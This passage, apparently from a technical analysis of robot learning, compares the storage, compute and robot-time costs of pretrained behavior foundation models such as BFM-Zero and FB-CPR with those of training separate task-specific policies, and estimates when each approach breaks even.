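| Stored for each task | Size | Size for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 1 KB | 1 MB, plus one shared actor of 128 MB |
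| Small actor trained from scratch | 0.9 MB | 0.9 GB |
| Fine-tuned BFM-Zero actor | 128 MB | 128 GB |
| Fine-tuned BFM-Zero, with critics | 1.8 GB | 1.8 TB |

The small actor has the three hidden layers that Seo and colleagues use for FastTD3, and the calculation assumes 100 inputs and 29 motors. The robot can run without the critics, but a developer would keep them to continue training later.

Fine-tuned weights take up about 125,000 times as much space as a task vector. But the shared BFM-Zero actor alone takes up as much space as 145 small from-scratch policies, so the BFM breaks even on storage with them at about 145 tasks. Disk space is cheap enough that few developers would choose a method to save it, but memory on the robot is more limited. Zeng and colleagues limit the size of their models partly because a robot has to compute an action at least 50 times a second and still have capacity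 for other software.

Switching vectors is also quicker than loading a new network. The robot can change from walking to crouching by replacing 256 numbers between one action and the next. BFM-Zero follows a recorded motion by using a new vector at every step, so a ten-second motion takes 500 vectors, or about half a megabyte, which is more than half the size of a small policy.

Task vectors work only with the BFM they were inferred for, so when the developer pretrains a replacement, the user has to infer all of them again. This takes seconds per task if the reward formulas and labelled states are still available, but if the vectors came from long searches, the user has to repeat the searches. Existing task-specific policies keep working because they don't depend on a shared model.

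### Cheap simulation or scarce interaction

Separate policies make the most sense for a robot with a few fixed jobs and a good simulator. A warehouse robot that only has to walk, lift a box and put it down needs perhaps a dozen rewards, counting revisions. Training a policy for each at 3 GPU-hours takes 36 GPU-hours, less than the estimate for BFM-Zero's pretraining alone. The developer can also tune each policy without damaging the others, and avoids the performance loss that comes from making one model handle every reward.

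The break-even number also applies to one robot body at a time. Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero for a second humanoid, the Booster T1, with the settings they used for the Unitree G1. Reusing the settings saved engineering work, but the second robot still needed its own pretraining. A company with five different robots and 20 tasks for each should compare P with 20 tasks, not 100.

The main argument for pretraining is often that training on physical robots is slow and a fall can be expensive. If fine-tuning reaches a given score in 400,000 steps and training from scratch takes 900,000, then at 50 actions a second the robot trains for about 2 hours instead of 5. Pretraining in a simulator uses no robot time, so P is zero when measured in robot hours, and fine-tuning saves time from the first task.

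A simulator that is good enough for pretraining is often good enough to train the task-specific policy, and then S is also zero in robot time. The BFM has an advantage when only the task is hard to simulate, for instance because the reward depends on a person's reaction. It also has one when the robot must respond before anyone can set up a new training run, or when its owner has neither a simulator nor the staff to use one. Where no simulator exists, pretraining on recordings from real robots could help if the recordings cover enough behavior.

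People who use a published model do not need to pretrain one, so for them P is zero and they save on every task where A is below S. Sikchi and colleagues, for example, adapted the FB-CPR model that Tirinzoni and colleagues released instead of training their own. Counting P again for each of these users would overstate the total, since one pretraining run serves all of them.

The number of tasks also grows when the public chooses them. If 10,000 people a day each described a new behavior for an animated humanoid, training a policy for each request at 15 minutes apiece would take 2,500 GPU-hours a day, and every user would have to wait. FB-CPR, at 12 seconds per request, would take 33 GPU-hours a day. Even if pretraining the BFM took a thousand GPU-hours, the service would save more than that on the first day. Running four hours of ReLA for every request would take 40,000 GPU-hours a day, 16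 times as many as training each policy from scratch.
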